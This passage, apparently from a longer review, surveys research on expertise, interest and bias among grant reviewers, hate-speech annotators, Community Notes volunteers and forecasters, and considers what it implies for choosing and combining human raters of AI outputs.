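Applications for the NIH's main research grant, worth $1.7 million on average, go to panels of about 30 scientists. Up to three members first assess each application, and then the whole panel discusses the stronger ones and votes. The NIH funds applications almost entirely in order of score. Li studied 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH rules keep an applicant's coauthors and colleagues from the same institution out of the decision but let reviewers judge applicants whose research they use.

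Comparing applicants who have close reviewers with those who don't would be misleading, because better scientists attract more citations. Li avoided this problem by using the difference between permanent and temporary panel members. Permanent members serve for four years and typically give the first assessment of eight to ten applications, while temporary members assess one or two and often miss the votes on the rest. The two groups have similar publication records, and 40% of the temporary members at a given meeting later became permanent.

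Suppose two applicants at the same meeting each have one close reviewer, but only one reviewer is permanent. The applicants should be about equally good on average, so a difference in their chances of funding should come from the permanent reviewer's greater influence.

Li also needed a measure of quality that worked for rejected applications. Applicants for this grant need such strong preliminary results that they often publish the research even if the NIH turns them down. Li therefore counted citations, up to 2008, to papers that the applicant published on the proposal's topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. The NIH's institutes have different budgets, so some applications with the same score from the same meeting get funded and others don't. The funded and unfunded applications had similar measured quality, which suggests that winning a grant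 did not inflate the measure.

In simplified form, Li then estimated

chance of funding = a + b × closeness + c × quality + d × closeness × quality

where closeness refers to permanent members. The full version also controls for the total number of close reviewers, the applicant's record and the meeting. The coefficient b measures bias, the advantage that close applicants get however good their work is. The coefficient d measures information, or how much more the panel responds to quality when an influential member knows the area. In signal detection terms, b resembles a shift in the criterion and d a gain in sensitivity.

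### What closeness did to the panels

Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding, which averaged 21%, by about 0.5 percentage points regardless of quality. An increase in quality of about a quarter of a standard deviation would have given the same advantage.

Panels also became better at recognising quality. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 percentage points for applicants with no close permanent panel member, and by 1.09 points for those with at least one. The second effect is more than 50% larger, although a later draft put the difference at 30%, according to Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*.

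To find the net effect, Li estimated what would have happened if panels had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. The published article concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. This comparison removes the influence of members' expertise as well as their favouritism. Removing only the favouritism would be better still, but Li told the American Economic Association, in *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that this is much harder.

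Panels differed by much more than closeness could explain. At the median panel, an application one standard deviation better was 6.3% more likely to get funding. At the 75th percentile it was 13.3% more likely, and in the worst quarter of panels it was less likely. Ignoring closeness would have lowered the median only from 6.3% to 4.7%. If specialists who rate AI outputs vary as much, a developer may gain more from finding out which of them are accurate than from deciding whether to let them judge their own field.

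### Can citations stand in for quality?

Citations partly reflect what a field likes. If everyone in a subfield overrates a method, they will fund proposals that use it and later cite the resulting papers, and their shared mistake will look like good judgement.

Li acknowledges a related problem, that well-known scientists attract citations because they are well known. This would make favouritism towards them look justified, so the true bias could be larger than the estimate. Comparing applicants with the same number of close reviewers helps, since those applicants are probably about equally well known. It helps less with research fashions, because permanent members who favour their subfield for four years could help it grow, and a larger subfield produces more papers that cite its earlier work.

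Citations predicted funding better for close applicants than for others, which is a reasonable reply to the concern that Li mistook reviewers' insight for bias. If reviewers were recognising good research that other scientists undervalue, citations would have predicted funding less well for close applicants. But citations would also predict funding better if reviewers were merely good at guessing their colleagues' tastes.

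In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, Li and Leila Agha found that a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Review panels therefore seem to predict more than academic popularity, but the study did not compare reviewers close to an applicant's field with more distant ones.

In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) compared how well scores from expert and other reviewers predicted the outcomes of funded projects, using 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder in Denmark. They measured how similar each proposal's title and summary were to the reviewer's past papers, and classed the closest quarter of reviewer-proposal pairings as expert. They then divided the scores into five equal groups. When an expert's score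 was one group worse, the funded project received 63% fewer citations, or 44% fewer after adjustment for field and year. It also received 44% less attention in places such as the news, social media and policy reports. Scores from other reviewers did not significantly predict any of these outcomes.

The field adjustment makes it less likely that experts only seemed accurate because they worked in large or fast-growing fields. However, the researchers could observe outcomes only for funded projects. Their correction for this assumes that a reviewer's workload affected funding decisions but was unrelated to the quality of the proposals. That assumption would be wrong if busy months attracted weaker proposals.

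The experts were also too generous. They gave slightly better scores than other reviewers, although the funded projects they had scored did less well on average. Their negative opinions were generally accurate, but they made large errors when they praised a proposal. By contrast, according to Franzoni and colleagues, Li's panels were better at identifying strong proposals when they had close members, but no better at identifying weak ones. The disagreement matters because overseers mostly need to catch bad work. The Danish data are more relevant to individual raters because they contain each reviewer's own score, whereas Li had only the panel's final decision.

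### When specialists are harsher

Reviewers can also be more severe on work close to their own. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment at a US medical school offering grants for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 researchers, some of whom worked on the disease, to review 15 short proposals each, chosen at random from 150. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals, and scored each one's likely impact from 1 to 10. The team measured closeness by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's papers.

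Scores rose by about 1.1 points from the closest pairings of reviewer and proposal to the most distant. The difference was still about 0.9 points when the researchers compared each reviewer's scores only with that reviewer's other scores. The researchers had assigned the proposals at random, so the specialists' lower scores can't be due to their getting worse proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues think that anyone can see a proposal's promise, but only a specialist can see many of the reasons it might fail. The specialists may instead have been stricter than other reviewers but equally good at telling strong proposals from weak ones. The study can't rule this out, because it had no independent measure of the proposals' quality.

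The researchers offer some indirect evidence that specialists were more discerning. Ranking the proposals by the closest reviewer's score alone moved them an average of 32 places out of 150 from the group's ranking. But individual scores were so noisy that almost any single reviewer's ranking would probably have differed from the group's by a similar amount. When the researchers statistically removed some of this noise, the specialists' rankings of the best proposals moved even further from the group's. This could be because the specialists were more discerning or because they shared a bias.

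The experiment gives some reason to doubt that rivalry made specialists harsher. A jealous reviewer should be hardest on direct competitors, but scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to the reviewer's own work, with no sharp drop for the closest ones. Senior and junior reviewers did not differ significantly in how they responded to closeness, but that comparison used only 689 of the 2,130 scores and was too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

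Gallo and colleagues found that specialists were harsher in ordinary grant reviews too, even though reviewers knew who the applicants were. They analysed 1,450 reviews that the American Institute of Biological Sciences organised for a biomedical funder. Each reviewer scored an application on a five-point scale and rated their own expertise in its subject. Scores were 0.15 points worse for each additional standard deviation of self-rated expertise. Reviewers may have claimed more expertise after writing a harsh review, to give it more weight.

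Reviewers' expertise made less difference when either the reviewer or the applicant was senior. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may know an applicant's record and forgive weaknesses in the proposal because of it. Reviewers with more expertise did not agree with each other more often. Among applications with an average score in the top 15%, the two reviewers agreed that the application was good enough only about a third of the time, whether or not they were highly expert.

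### Why closeness helps in one place and hurts in another

| Study | What counted as close | Reviewers knew the applicant | Setting | Close reviewers were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Reviewer had cited applicant | Yes | Standing panels | More favourable |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Similar text | Yes | Standing committees | Slightly more favourable |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Similar keywords | No | One-off exercise | Harsher |
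| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewer's own rating | Yes | Usually one application each | Harsher |

Specialists may favour applicants close to their own field when they can gain from it, though this is a guess based on only four studies that differ in many ways. The two settings where closeness helped applicants both had standing committees that divided money between areas of research. Members who serve for years have repeated chances to steer money towards their own area. Gallo and colleagues' reviewers had less to gain, because they usually judged a single application and had no fixed budget to divide. Hiding names can't fully explain the difference, because these reviewers knew the applicants and were still harsher. Panel discussion can't either, because the reviewers in Denmark gave their scores before their committee met.

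Li's measure of closeness, whether a reviewer has cited the applicant, also partly reflects approval, because reviewers usually cite work they have found useful. A reviewer who shares an applicant's keywords may think the applicant's work is wrong. Boudreau and colleagues obscure this difference by misdescribing Li's measure as applicants citing reviewers.

The same person can both notice more flaws and favour their own field. Suppose a specialist sees three flaws in a proposal, an outsider sees one, and each flaw lowers the score by half a point. The specialist's score will be one point lower than the outsider's. If the specialist also adds a point and a half for any work that promotes the field, their score will be half a point higher instead. The specialist has the same knowledge in both cases, so average severity is very weak evidence of expertise.

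Loyalty to one approach is even harder to see in an average. A reviewer who has spent twenty years on one theory of a disease may praise proposals that build on it and attack proposals that challenge it. Both kinds of proposal would count as close if they shared the reviewer's keywords, so the two biases could cancel out.

### Reviewers who choose what they review

Choosing to review something is a better sign of interest than being an expert in it. Gallo and colleagues' reviewers saw an application's title, abstract and lead scientist before deciding whether to review it for a very small fee. In the institute's experience, their decisions depended largely on how well the application matched their expertise, whether they had a conflict of interest, and whether they had time.

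Even among these volunteers, those closest to the subject were the harshest, so choosing a proposal doesn't seem to stop specialists from criticising it. But the study had no comparison group of reviewers who couldn't choose their proposals, and 90% of the reviews came from people who rated their expertise in the top two grades or close to them. The expertise scale also mixed knowledge with interest. Its middle grade, for example, described people whose knowledge came from "interest in the major discipline".

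Many computer science conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review. A bid may show curiosity, but a reviewer might also bid to help a friend, block a rival or get an easy paper. Organisers could separate the effect of choice from the effect of knowledge by collecting bids and then randomly giving each reviewer some papers they had bid for and some equally familiar ones they had not. Developers could do the same with raters and batches of model outputs, and measure accuracy by planting faults in the outputs.

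### From colleagues' proposals to model outputs

None of these four studies involved AI outputs, so any lesson for rating AI outputs is an inference. Knowledge of flaws seems the advantage most likely to carry over. It helped the NASA scientists described earlier catch conceptual errors in answers about their own papers. It may help more in rating AI outputs than in grant review, because an error such as a wrong dosage is already present when the rater reads the answer, whereas a grant reviewer has to predict how years of research will turn out.

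Some of the harms of favouritism should disappear when specialists judge a chatbot's answers, because approving an answer doesn't fund a colleague or a new laboratory in the reviewer's subfield. Li's estimate of the net benefit also leaves out harm to people who expect unfair treatment. The American Economic Association describes Li's concern that a clubby field may put off newcomers, and Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, quotes Li asking whether a researcher who expects bias will put as much effort into an application. This discouragement doesn't arise with a language model, so the balance could favour specialists more than it does at the NIH.

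Specialists could still be biased when no colleague stands to benefit. The American Economic Association suggests that reviewers may value research like their own simply because it interests them. A surgeon and a physiotherapist could disagree about a chatbot's advice on back pain because each finds their own treatment more convincing. A specialist may also reject a correct answer because its method is unfamiliar. In the study by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores, although the researchers could not vary novelty at random.

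Specialists may also worry about their jobs. A translator who expects a model to take over their work has a reason to look harder for mistakes, and perhaps to object to sentences that are fine. They would then miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. The Danish experts' criticism was more reliable than their praise, but a developer could not assume the same of raters who wanted the model to fail.

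Developers could test for this by showing translators the same sentences, randomly labeled as human or machine translations. If the translators objected more often to those labeled as machine translations, their knowledge of the language could not explain the difference.

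## Do people who care about a contested subject label it differently?

When two raters disagree about whether a joke about immigrants is hateful, it is hard to say which of them is biased, because no later result will make either label look better or worse, as finished research can for a grant reviewer's choices. Developers still need these labels to train content filters and to teach chatbots what not to write.

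Research on raters who care about a contested subject often confuses the direction of their opinion (which side they take) with the strength of their involvement (how much the subject matters to them). Two campaigners on opposite sides of the gun debate differ in direction but may be equally involved, whereas a voter who mildly supports gun control has little involvement. Involvement is closer to interest than direction is, although it can also come from having a personal stake in the subject. Most studies of contested labels measure only direction.

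### Activists, attitudes and hate speech

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared hate speech labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with those from crowdworkers. Both groups labelled nearly 7,000 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. The crowdworkers were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, but this does not show that those labels were more accurate, because consistent labels are easier to learn whether or not they are right.

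The activists differed from the crowdworkers in direction, involvement and knowledge all at once. Their knowledge may explain their restraint, since someone who has read a lot of abuse can probably tell when a person is quoting an insult to complain about it.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured raters' beliefs directly. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs could account for about a third of the variation between raters. The correlation was 0.53 for the belief that hate speech is harmful and −0.44 for being conservative. A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found weaker associations in the same direction, perhaps partly because it measured each belief with a single question.

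Conservative raters and those with high scores for racist beliefs were less likely than others to call anti-Black posts toxic, but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. One would expect this pattern from raters with prior commitments, but not from raters who were simply more lenient.

Most of these scales measure which side people take rather than how much they care. The scale about the harm of hate speech comes closest to measuring how much they care, because people who think hate speech does serious damage probably care about it more. But it also places them on one side of an argument about censorship.

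Attitudes don't shift labels along a simple left-right line. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 crowdworkers relabel 1,600 social media posts for *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*. In their statistical model, a woman with moderate attitudes has about a 70% chance of calling a post sexist. That chance rises to 97% if she scores high on right-wing authoritarianism, which involves attachment to tradition, and falls to 30% if she scores high on social dominance, the view that some groups naturally rank above others. People who opposed feminist demands were also less likely to call posts sexist.

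Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarian raters may hold traditional views of women that seem protective, while socially dominant raters may share the hostility in the posts. Because both attitudes are more common on the right, a study that recorded only raters' party might find no difference.

These results are very uncertain. High authoritarianism multiplied the odds of a "sexist" label by about 14, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 90, and the effect of very high authoritarianism was not significant. The raters' agreement (α) was 0.02, barely above chance.

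More "sexist" labels don't necessarily mean better detection either. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) studied how crowdworkers label sexist and misogynistic tweets. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, workers who scored lower for benevolent sexism agreed more with experts. Jiang and colleagues associate these seemingly kind attitudes with authoritarianism, so some of the authoritarian raters' extra labels may be false alarms.

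### Strict about some things only

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how uneven one person's strictness can be. Six raters recruited through Prolific judged whether comments on German political parties' TikTok videos were hostile to immigrants. One rater judged 37% of the comments hostile, while the other raters' rates ranged from about 18% to 28%. The table compares this rater with the average of the other five on four topics.

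| Topic of the comments | Strictest rater | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | 65% | 25% |
| Ukraine and Ukrainians | 83% | 55% |
| Afghanistan, Syria and Turkey | 50% | 46% |
| Support for the far-right AfD party | 6% | 5% |

The researchers did not ask raters about their interest in the subject, and they acknowledge that they did not screen for political views, so their data can't show whether the strictest rater cared especially about economic arguments against immigration. The instructions listed blaming immigrants for social or economic problems as a form of negative portrayal, and this rater may instead have applied that line more literally than the others did.

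An independent expert relabelled 120 of the comments and agreed with the majority on 88% of them. The expert labelled some comments that favoured restricting immigration as not hostile because they contained no clear insult, although the instructions listed demands for stricter borders as hostile. Neither the majority's labels nor the expert's can therefore settle whether the strict rater was wrong.

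The question raters answer may affect how much their opinions influence their labels. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, asked 398 people whether sentences from news articles expressed the view that global warming is a serious concern. Republicans were only about 1.05 times as likely as others to say that a typical sentence expressed this view. The raters were judging what a sentence meant, not whether they agreed with it.

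Loyalty seems to have more influence on judgments of whether a claim is true. *Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) describes a study by La Barbera and colleagues in which Republican voters rated statements by Republican politicians as more truthful than Democratic voters did, and the reverse held for Democratic politicians. The gap for Republican politicians appeared at every level of actual truthfulness. This looks more like a shift in threshold than an inability to tell true statements from false ones.

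### Volunteers who check the other side

As far as anyone knows, none of these raters chose the subject out of interest. The volunteers in Birdwatch, which Twitter launched in 2021 and later renamed Community Notes, are a closer match for people who care about a subject. They write notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. Nobody assigns them posts, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report in *Birdwatch* that most notes and ratings concerned posts people found while using Twitter normally.

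*Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found that these volunteers judged along party lines. They were more likely to write negative evaluations of political opponents' posts and to call opponents' notes unhelpful. The political leanings of the people involved predicted these judgements much better than the content of the posts or notes did. The study did not compare more involved volunteers with less involved ones, so it does not show whether stronger motivation makes volunteers more partisan.

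Still, the volunteers' flags were often reasonable. According to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the posts that volunteers had flagged as misleading, and at least one professional agreed with the volunteers on 86% of them. Martel called partisanship "a good incentive for people to fact-check content".

Requiring only one professional to agree is a generous standard. If two fact-checkers each independently called 60% of posts misleading, at least one would do so for 84% of posts. Checking only flagged posts also can't show which misleading posts the volunteers missed, and the ones partisans miss are likely to come from their own side.

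Suppose that each volunteer flags 60% of false posts by opponents but only 10% of those by allies. Three volunteers from the same party, working independently, would catch 94% of their opponents' false posts but only 27% of their allies'. Adding three volunteers from the other party would raise the rate to 95% for both sides. Partisan overseers can therefore be useful if both parties take part, but a group recruited from one party could miss most of its own side's false posts even if almost everything it flags is false.

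### Why caring could distort judgement

Motivated reasoning is thinking that aims at a preferred conclusion. The best-known evidence for it in politics comes from *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006). Taber and Lodge asked students to assess arguments about gun control and affirmative action as fairly as they could. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They spent longer on opposing arguments, mostly thinking of objections, and when they could choose what to read, they preferred sources that shared their views.

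These effects were strongest among students who held strong opinions and those who knew the most about politics. Taber and Lodge therefore measured something close to involvement as well as which side students took, although people can hold strong opinions about a subject without being very curious about it.

These results complicate the idea that interested raters try harder. A committed rater may check every claim in an answer they dislike, then skim one they like. They would seem highly engaged if judged by their average time per answer, yet they would miss more errors in the answers that most needed their scrutiny.

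Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, argued that ability can make this worse. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results from an imaginary study. In one version, it showed how patients' rashes changed with and without a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

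Only 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who did not, even though the 223 improvements make the cream look effective. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to notice the lower rate. Other participants saw the same kind of table about whether banning concealed handguns had reduced crime. For that table, numerical skill helped mainly when the right answer suited a participant's politics, so the most numerate participants were the most divided.

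A possible explanation is that people accept the obvious reading if they like it and do the arithmetic only if they don't. Skilled people gain more from doing the arithmetic, so they also gain more from doing it selectively.

Later studies disagree about whether this pattern is real. Nurse and Grant (2020) found a similar pattern with data about climate change, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. On this evidence, developers have no good reason to avoid able raters.

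Researchers also dispute what such experiments measure. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand pointed out in 2020 that people with different politics usually start with different beliefs about the facts. Someone who has read ten studies showing that a policy works can reasonably doubt an eleventh that shows the opposite, without any wish to protect their party. A rater's prior beliefs can still cause errors, but new information might correct these more easily than errors caused by party loyalty.

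### When both camps have to agree

Birdwatch originally recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". On 28 February 2022, Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which looks for notes that people with different views both find helpful. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, describe how it predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

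Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(rater) is how lenient the rater is, and i(note) is how helpful the note seems after allowing for everything else. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers these viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without data on which party a rater supports. It publishes a note only if i(note) is at least 0.40.

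For example, suppose that nine raters on the left like a note and one on the right does not. The note has 90% support and would pass the old rule. Another note has support from four of five raters on each side, so it has 80% support and would fail. If left is +1 and right is −1, and the other terms are ignored, the first note gets

i(note) + f(note) = 1

i(note) − f(note) = 0

so i(note) is 0.5. The second note gets 0.8 because its support doesn't depend on viewpoint. Actual scores are lower, partly because the algorithm penalises large values of i(note) five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores. It therefore credits a note with general helpfulness only when shared politics cannot explain the ratings.

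In a December 2021 survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. This was no better than the average for all the notes tested. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree. Democrats found the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by other methods, and Republicans about 10 points.

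Some of this advantage may have been luck, because Twitter used the same survey to choose between several algorithms. In a second survey, in April 2022, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 26%. That survey did not test the 84% rule again, so it can't show how much of the advantage remained.

The new rule may also have changed how volunteers behave. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it. A measure of how neatly contributors divided into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Both changes also appeared among people who contributed in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain them, but other events during those months could.

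Contributors seem to have become more critical of each other, but less along party lines. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the rules for writing notes may have encouraged criticism. New contributors had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that matched the eventual consensus, and it is easier to reject a note for one obvious flaw than to check all its sources.

The evidence that the notes improved is weak. Ten independent evaluators scored 160 notes and gave higher average scores to those written after the change, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

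Requiring agreement also leaves many good notes unpublished. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report that found that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation did not get enough agreement. The facts that one party refuses to accept may be the ones that need notes. Bertani and colleagues cite research showing that published notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, while half of all reposts happen within about six hours.

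Motivated raters can also exploit the rule. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could block helpful notes, and other work in which accounts manipulated the algorithm by pretending to agree across party lines. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that notes that were published and later disappeared had more polarised ratings than notes that stayed up. Removing the ratings of people with dissimilar views raised the lost notes' scores the most. Those raters may have been protecting their side or may have spotted real faults.

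The number of notes a person rates is the closest thing to a measure of involvement on the site. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) examines 18.2 million ratings from 733,750 people, about 25 each on average, of notes on posts by Republican and Democratic accounts. Someone who rates thousands of notes may be curious about politics, but they may also dislike the other party or have a lot of free time.

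### When a difference is not an error

A rule that requires broad agreement works badly if only a few people can see the problem. People who have heard insults about their own group for years learn the code words and notice when an innocent-looking question is the start of an attack. Jiang and colleagues cite standpoint theory, which holds that only people with relevant experience can recognise subtle abuse such as stereotypes.

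Suppose one of ten raters has this experience and correctly labels a post as abusive. Under majority voting, that label counts as an error, and a company that keeps only raters who agree with the majority may dismiss the one person who understood the post. On this view, caring about a subject is part of how people come to understand it, so a developer who removes the most involved raters to reduce bias also removes knowledge. Birdwatch's early algorithm carried a similar risk. It excluded raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, and its filters together removed roughly half of all raters.

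Dialect provides good evidence for this argument. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes research in which raters unfamiliar with African American English were more likely to label posts in it as racist, even when native speakers might not. In this case, people who know the dialect can correct false alarms raised by outsiders.

Some questions are about how the people affected react. For example, if a developer wants to know whether a post offends Black readers, those readers' reactions determine the answer. In Sap and colleagues' larger sample, Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white raters scored them 3.59. If each group was reporting its own reaction, neither figure is an error.

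However, belonging to a group does not guarantee insight. One study found that women labelled more posts as sexist than men did. In Jiang and colleagues' data, men seemed more likely to do so, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found that AI models' agreement with a rater depended much more on how far people disagreed about the text than on the rater's gender, race or education. Any group, including a prejudiced one, can also claim to see what others miss.

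When there is a right answer, insight and bias should produce different errors. The table shows three imaginary raters who judge equal numbers of outputs that favour each side of a dispute. The neutral and partisan raters have the same sensitivity (a d′ of 1.5), but the partisan is reluctant to object to outputs that favour their own side (c = 0.5) and inclined to object to those that favour the other (c = −0.5). The insightful rater has a d′ of 2.5 and favours neither side.

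| | Faulty outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rater, all outputs | 77% | 23% |
| Partisan, own side's outputs | 60% | 11% |
| Partisan, other side's outputs | 89% | 40% |
| Partisan, all outputs | 75% | 25% |
| Insightful rater, all outputs | 89% | 11% |

Overall, the partisan looks almost the same as the neutral rater. On the other side's outputs, the partisan catches as many faults as the insightful rater, and the two can be told apart only by their false alarms. The planted faults proposed earlier should therefore come with matching sound outputs for each side. A rater with both insight and bias, like Li's grant reviewers, would have high sensitivity but still apply a different threshold to each side.

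Researchers could also change only the party or group that a sentence mentions. If the claim is equally true of both parties, a verdict that changes with the party's name suggests bias. The test works less well for insults, because a word that is harmless for one group may be a slur for another.

Explanations are another clue. If an involved rater can point to a code word's history, others can check it and learn to spot the word in new posts. Researchers could also have raters argue for labels known to be wrong, to check whether the others have learned something or just given in.

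To find out what involvement itself does, researchers would have to measure it separately from direction, and recruit strongly and weakly involved people on both sides. A simple model would be

strictness = a + b × side + c × involvement + d × side × involvement

where side is +1 or −1, b is the effect of direction, and c is whether involved people are stricter in general. If b is positive, a positive d means that the two sides move further apart as people care more, as Taber and Lodge's results would suggest. A negative d means that they move closer together, which is what one would expect if caring led both sides to learn the same facts. None of the labelling studies above was designed to estimate d.

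## Can good raters be chosen in advance, and how should their judgements be combined?

Developers usually have to hire raters before seeing much of their work. They can choose raters by traits, such as interest in the subject, or by performance on a trial batch. They can then combine several raters' verdicts so that one person's mistakes matter less.

### Who is inconsistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether personal traits predict which raters will be inconsistent. Most of their evidence comes from a dataset described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). One hundred people recruited through Prolific each scored the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

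Nobody scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. Three AI models sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Then, for each theme in which a rater had scored at least five requests, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's own scores

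The random sets are the same size as the theme, and dividing by their variance adjusts for how much of the scale each rater uses. A rater gets 0 if they give every request in a theme the same score, and about 1 if their scores vary as much within the theme as they do in general.

The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Keeping only that half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract says that filtering shifts it by over 13.

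Li and colleagues also report in the abstract that filtering changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the simulation behind this figure, they repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two counts, but a developer would keep only the more consistent raters. The researchers also chose borderline requests, 84% of them from the middle of the intended range of harm, so filtering would probably change fewer verdicts in ordinary data.

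A more basic problem is that the measure may count real distinctions as noise. One rater might give 80 to every request about self-harm and 20 to every request about privacy. Another might give 10 to a worried parent's question about self-harm and 90 to a request for a method, and make similar distinctions in every theme. The first rater's inconsistency would be 0 and the second's about 1, even though the second had read more carefully. Li and colleagues wrote requests that ranged from benign to harmful, so there were real distinctions to make. This problem could also explain why the "consistent" raters seemed stricter, since people who object to a whole topic will call more requests harmful than people who object only to the worst requests. If so, removing the "inconsistent" raters might remove those with the fewest false alarms.

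Some of the inconsistency is certainly real. In a second dataset, PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The PluriHarms data included three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, and a rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the average scores for the two reactor requests differed by 15 points, so many raters evidently saw a difference.

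Raters' traits explained very little about who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues' model of the PluriHarms data included 14 characteristics, such as age, education, politics, social media use and experience of online abuse, and none was significant at the usual 5% level. There was also little for traits to explain, because by the model's estimates only about 11% of the remaining variation in inconsistency was between raters, compared with 51% between themes. A developer might gain more by rewriting confusing items than by replacing raters.

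The 14 traits did not include interest in a theme. The other 37% of the variation includes cases where a rater was more consistent on one theme than on another, after allowing for how hard each theme was for everyone. If interest in a theme makes raters more consistent on it, the effect would appear in that 37%, and general traits such as age or education could not reveal it. The study therefore gives good reason not to screen raters by demographics, but little evidence about interest.

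### Forecasters who keep checking

Forecasting offers better evidence about what predicts accuracy, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 people through a two-year tournament with 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. People gave probabilities and could revise them until the question closed. Their error on each question was the squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, summed over each possible outcome, so giving 75% to an event that occurred scored 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

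The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with error. Negative numbers mean that people who scored higher on the measure were more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Intelligence tests | −0.22 |
| Knowledge of politics | −0.22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | 0.07 (not significant) |

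The three traits together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the first two behaviours. This suggests that developers would learn more about raters' accuracy from watching them work than from giving them questionnaires.

However, people who update their forecasts are more accurate partly because they have seen later news. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts, updating no longer predicted accuracy. A rater checking a finished answer gets no new information by waiting, so frequent revision may not be a sign of a good rater. Time spent before forecasting still predicted accuracy on first forecasts, which makes it more relevant to rating.

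The size of people's revisions may be a better indicator of judgement. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found that people who revised their forecasts in small steps were more accurate. According to an article in Scientific American, these people also made unusually accurate first estimates and did well on tests of reasoning, but were not especially hardworking, knowledgeable or open-minded.

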